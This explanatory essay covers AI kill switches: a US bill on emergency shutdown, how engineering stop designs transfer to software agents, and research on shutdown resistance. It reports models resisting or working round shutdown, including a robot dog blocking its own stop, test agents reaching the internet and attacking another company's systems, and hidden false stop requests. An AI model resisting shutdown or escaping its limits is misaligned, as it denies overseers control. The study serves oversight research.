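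The bill's 13 July draft covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a model or moving work that depends on it to a backup. These graduated measures fit the range of stops that Feldgoise and colleagues describe.

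After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so a very large one might treat the fine as a business expense for a while.

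Covered incidents include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The department could reply that the test had effectively ended once the agents were attacking another company's computers. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

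Also, the department can use its emergency power only after it determines that an incident has occurred. If an agent does its damage in minutes, the company would have to act first under its own procedures, and it may hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" for using a kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. A legal duty to have a switch doesn't change those incentives by itself, although the prospect of a government order might.

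*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two more House bills followed. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

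## Which lessons carry over to software AI agents?

Most of what engineers have learned about stopping machines also applies to AI agents, but each lesson needs some adjustment. Unlike a physical machine, an agent has no brakes to wear out, and it may be running in several places at once. It can also read an order to stop and write a reason for carrying on.

### Keeping the stop outside the agent

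A rocket's termination unit has its own power and wiring, so a fault that sends the rocket off course can't also disable the stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark for AI kill switches, applies the same principle to software by placing the ability to halt a process outside the process itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways, points out that this is feasible because the harness, not the model, carries out the actions. Closing the harness's account or cutting its connection stops the agent regardless of what the model writes.

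An agent therefore shouldn't hold any password that controls its own stop. If the stop mechanism fails, the agent should stop. The relay on the Goodwood drone instead let the motors keep running if the kill switch lost power. For a software agent, if the service that grants its permissions goes down, the agent should lose those permissions.

Opening a contactor stops a motor because the contactor sits in the only circuit between the motor and its power supply. An AI agent may have several routes to the systems it acts on. It may have found extra keys or opened new accounts while it worked, and nobody can cut a connection they don't know about. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from environments that were meant to have no route to it.

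### A control within reach

Summer Yue had to run to the computer that hosted her email agent, much as the men in the 1984 robot accident had to fetch a second pendant. This is easy to fix in software, because a stop button can be on every phone and laptop the owner uses.

Permission to use an emergency stop is harder to arrange. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Even when anyone can press the button, as on an escalator, it may go unused. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes.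 Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked, but telling everyone who works near an agent how to stop it, and that they may, takes almost no effort.

Designers have to restrict who can press an AI agent's stop button, because otherwise strangers on another continent could press it. Escalator makers don't need this restriction, because only people nearby can reach the button.

### Counting the overrun

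For a robot arm, delay turns into distance. For an agent, it turns into a number of actions:

overrun = rate of changes × (time to notice + time to halt)

Suppose an agent makes 2 irreversible changes a second. Someone notices a problem after 60 seconds, and the halt takes effect 120 seconds later. By then the agent has made 2 × (60 + 120) = 360 changes, two-thirds of them after someone noticed the problem. The table varies these invented figures.

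| What is different | Irreversible changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 |
| An alarm notices within 5 seconds | 250 |
| The halt takes 5 seconds | 130 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| The agent may make only one change every 10 seconds | 18 |
| An automatic cutoff acts after 50 changes | 50 |
| Ten copies of the agent are running | 3,600 |

Slowing the agent down helps as much as speeding up both the alarm and the halt. Robot makers limit an arm to 250 millimetres per second during teaching for the same reason. A limit that actually blocked orders would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss.

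Early warning helps automatic stops more than it helps people. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent taking two steps a second, that is less than two seconds' notice.

An agent has no momentum, so its overrun doesn't grow with the square of its speed, as a braking distance does. But commands it has already sent to another program may still run after it halts. If 40 are waiting there, the total in the example rises from 360 to 400. Software can also hold an agent's actions long enough for someone to cancel them, which isn't possible with a press or robot arm. If outgoing emails wait five minutes in an outbox, all 360 are still there when the agent halts after three minutes, and the owner can delete them.

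### What carries on after the halt

A machine without power may still have a raised load or a charged capacitor, and a halted agent may have already set other work in motion. It may have scheduled a job for Monday, started sub-agents to work on parts of the task, or sent an order that a supplier is already filling. Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set sequence because an abrupt halt can itself cause a chemical release.

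A sensible shutdown of an agent might begin by blocking new work and cancelling scheduled jobs. Sub-agents should probably stop before the main agent's records disappear, since those records may be the only list of what it started. If the agent is doing serious damage, though, the first step is to cut its access.

Stopping an agent can leave changes half-finished, which is a problem even if the agent was doing nothing wrong. Suppose it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. A halt after 4,000 leaves two incomplete databases, and a program that reads only one of them will miss customers. Stopping the walking humanoid with one foot in the air causes a similar problem. Databases can avoid half-finished changes with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all.

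A grinding wheel eventually coasts to a stop even without a brake, but a forgotten scheduled job doesn't run down. It can do as much harm three months after someone stops the agent as on the day of the stop.

### Permission that runs out

The software version of a dead-man switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. When it expires, every copy of the agent that needs it to act stops, including copies nobody knows about.

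Permissions that expire after a set time don't stop a fast agent soon enough. An agent making two changes a second could make 1,200 under a ten-minute permission and 7,200 with a key that lasts an hour. It would be better to limit the number of changes, to 50 for example, because that limit holds however quickly the agent works.

People can come to renew an agent's permission out of habit, just as a train driver can silence the vigilance alarm without looking at the track. A renewal request that lists what the agent has done since the last one gives the person something to check, but few people will read the lists carefully if they get fifty a day. Renewal also suits agents less well than trains, because a driver has to be in the cab anyway, while people use agents so that they can do something else. A permission that expires overnight stops harmless work as well as dangerous work.

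### Restarting on purpose

The driverless forklift in Washington State started again as soon as its sensors were clear, and operating systems and cloud services often restart an interrupted agent automatically too. A latched stop for an agent would need a record of the stop, kept where the agent can't alter it, that every copy and scheduled job must check before starting. Someone would have to clear the record before anyone could launch the agent as a separate step, just as a factory machine is reset and then restarted.

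ISO also calls for an inspection before a reset. OpenAI rebuilt a damaged service in early July and let its tests resume, and within days the agents had outside access again. Another restart that summer was more careful because it depended on a specific repair. On 12 June, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing a way round their safeguards. Anthropic disputed the need for the order. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages until 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method, as Perez describes.

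A worker resetting a robot cell can look inside to see whether anyone is there, but a person restarting a software agent can't inspect every system it has used and has to rely on activity logs. Those logs are useful only if the agent couldn't edit them.

### False stops

In the German surveys, people mostly defeated safeguards that got in the way of their work. Users are likely to do the same with an agent that asks for approval before touching each file. Defeating a machine guard took 12 minutes on average, but turning off an approval prompt may take a few seconds in a settings menu. Users are more likely to leave prompts on if they appear only before irreversible actions.

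Outsiders can also exploit an agent that stops too readily. Perez reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) examines false stop commands against robots run by language models. The attacks used only legitimate safety commands and required a nearby speaker or access to the robot's network. Someone that close could often unplug the robot or block its path instead, so the danger is modest for now.

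Outsiders could trigger Poland's Radio-Stop, but only by sending a particular radio signal. A model responds to the meaning of text, so a sentence hidden in a document might halt it. A stop button in the harness, the software that runs the model, avoids this problem because it doesn't respond to text that the agent reads.

### Testing the stop

DGUV wants machines with vertical axes to test their brakes at least every eight hours. An agent's stop could be tested just as simply. Someone gives the agent harmless work that includes a scheduled job and a sub-agent, presses the stop, and counts what is still running ten minutes later.

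A drill has to include the failure the stop is meant to handle. The pedal at Waterfall passed every routine test because nobody tested it with a limp leg. Similarly, a drill in which an agent halts on request doesn't test whether the stop works on an agent that has frozen or ignores messages, so some drills should skip the request and go straight to the forced stop.

Brakes wear gradually, so it makes sense to test them on a regular schedule. An agent's software can change overnight with an update, so the time to test its stop is after any change to the model, the harness or the tools. Unlike a brake, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Test results may therefore be misleading for any stop that needs the model's cooperation, which is a good reason to prefer stops that don't.

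### Copies, backups and cheap pauses

A robot is in only one place, so cutting power to its motors stops its work. A program can run on a hundred computers, and a copy of a model's weights can outlast the company that trained it. Stopping one agent on one account is still easy. But once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't switch off the copies, so ending every use of the model is close to impossible.

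Copying also helps operators, who can save the exact state of a halted agent for investigators or test a new stop on a duplicate. Unlike a crushed hand, deleted files and databases can be restored from backups. But leaked secrets and most completed payments are as permanent as an injury. An agent that can only take reversible actions doesn't need nearly as strong a stop as one that can send money.

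Pausing an agent often does little harm. A coding agent can wait an hour and continue from the same line, while a drone that loses power in flight may crash. According to signal detection theory, when false alarms do little harm, stopping on weaker evidence is justified, perhaps even if it means pausing one safe action in five to catch nearly all the dangerous ones. But somebody has to look at each pause, and hundreds of agents waiting for answers could form the same kind of queue as the robotaxis in San Francisco. And if an agent controls something physical, such as a drone or a water plant, stopping the agent safely is as hard as stopping the drone or the plant.

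### Models that carried on

Unlike a robot arm, an AI model may be told that it is about to be shut down, and several experiments have tested what it does then.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the most comprehensive of these experiments, run by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Thirteen models each worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. When given no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

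Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that Grok 4 should comply even at the expense of its task. It dropped to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

The position of the instruction also mattered. Perez notes that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers use the system prompt to give a model standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over what users type.

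Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. Through the dog's camera, the model could see a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When it saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

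With only ten trials, the physical result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model may have interfered with shutdown at least as often on the real dog as in simulation. The button's design is more instructive than the exact rate. It looked like an emergency stop, but it worked through software that the model could interfere with, so it lacked an emergency stop's independence. A switch in the battery circuit would have stopped the dog regardless of what the model did.

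### Unwilling or confused?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less dramatic explanation. The researchers rebuilt the maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a strict measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to trigger the shutdown. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In many of the others, it did something fairly innocent, such as trying to submit the answers early.

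| What the researchers changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Told the model in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told it that shutdown outranks the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told it that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Asked for shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

The model's written reasoning supported this account. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Its two instructions conflicted, and it had no clear rule for choosing between them. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

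Palisade's clearer instructions had not completely stopped models from resisting shutdown, so Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's own instructions. Small differences in wording evidently matter a great deal. A course participant at BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, then spent a week trying to replicate both results on o4-mini. With Palisade's prompts, including an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4 per cent Palisade had reported. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

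One reader of DeepMind's post objected that working round a shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour people have worried about for decades, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reason to avoid shutdown but doesn't remove it. One of the post's authors replied that following instructions, plus a narrow interest in the task at hand, explains all the results without assuming a general drive to survive.

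DeepMind's explanation fits these particular experiments better. Under either explanation, though, the machine is still running after someone presses the button. The cause matters mainly for choosing a fix. Clearer wording should largely resolve confusion, but a model that had learned to treat interruptions as obstacles might find a way around the new wording too.

Thorstad warns against drawing conclusions about catastrophes from the maths test because it was a single task, no harm was at stake, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from Grok 4. The first two points are fair, but the third slightly understates resistance in other models, given the rate Palisade found in o4-mini.

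### Results for newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied conditions. It inserted a stop request at different points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then recorded the model's next response. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning about the budget. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator.

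Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or query result, so the models should have kept working.

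| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

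Without a signature check, a model that readily obeys real stop requests tends to obey false ones too, so the choice is again between missed stops and false stops. Ignoring an unsigned message that turns up mid-task can therefore be good judgement, so the middle column overstates defiance. Authentication seems to help a lot with genuine requests, but the false-request test had no signature check, so it doesn't show whether one would also protect Gemini 3.1 Pro from forgeries.

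Some models carried on even after verifying the signature. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. A common reason was unfinished work. After one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sets of tasks, models resisted least when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. That fits DeepMind's explanation well, because cancelling the task removes the conflict.

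The rates probably don't match real use exactly. Biyani and colleagues recorded one response to one request, so a model that didn't stop the first time might have stopped the second. They also counted some muddled answers in which a model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. But the test couldn't detect a model that tries to prevent anyone from sending a stop request. Two other AI models that judged the transcripts usually recognised the benchmark tasks as tests, but they identified the developers' sessions as tests less often.

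Unlike a contactor's, a model's failure rate also varies with the task. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent on another. An engineer can't use such a figure in a safety calculation without knowing what the agent will be doing when someone stops it.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and resolved their disagreements. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents, and built-in technical stops ended only 32. Only two were classified as a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, perhaps to find a better place to stop. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The 80 per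 cent isn't a failure rate for kill switches, because most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes, and cases where a stop prevented harm rarely get reported.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. It analyses a robot that wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off.

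Suppose an email agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner would welcome a clear-out of old messages, worth 10 points to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she would hate it, worth minus 20 points.

| Agent's choice | If she would welcome it | If she would hate it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

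Waiting for her decision is best because she will stop the agent only when stopping is better for her, and serving her interests is also the agent's objective. Waiting has an advantage only if the agent is uncertain about her wishes, because otherwise her decision adds no information.

It also depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e points, which beats acting alone only while e is below one-third. An agent that is 99 per cent sure she would welcome the clear-out does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. A later version of the game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise concludes that when people make mistakes,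 a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a robot that is too unsure of what people want isn't much use to them.

The original game assumes that the owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent has code for deleting files. The agent knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and the owner knows which version she has, but they can't tell each other. The payoffs are:

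| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always waits for the owner, the owner's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, and the average payoff is 1 point. If the agent runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, the average is 1.75 points. So an agent that completely shares its owner's goals can still do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational owner. If either could tell the other everything it knows, the better-informed one could decide. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can sometimes make the agent defer less.

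The off-switch game assumes that an agent has well-calibrated uncertainty about what its owner wants, and that asking takes none of the owner's time. Neither assumption holds for today's agents. The game's most useful practical lesson is that a confident agent is harder to stop than an uncertain one.

### Learning from being interrupted

Another branch of theory deals with reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot that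 could disable its shutdown button might learn to do that instead.

An agent is "safely interruptible" if repeated interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced action doesn't lower the value of the action before it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

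The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the designer has specified the reward correctly and that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. The chance that an interruption takes effect must also stay below 1 while the agent is still learning, although it can rise towards 1. A factory would want its emergency stop to work reliably from the start. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together, where interruptions may change what the group learns.

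These results cover only part of how companies train language models. Training often also involves policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes such methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle scheduled shutdowns. An agent that knows it will be switched off at two in the morning should save its work beforehand without trying to postpone the shutdown, and they suspect this needs a completely different solution.
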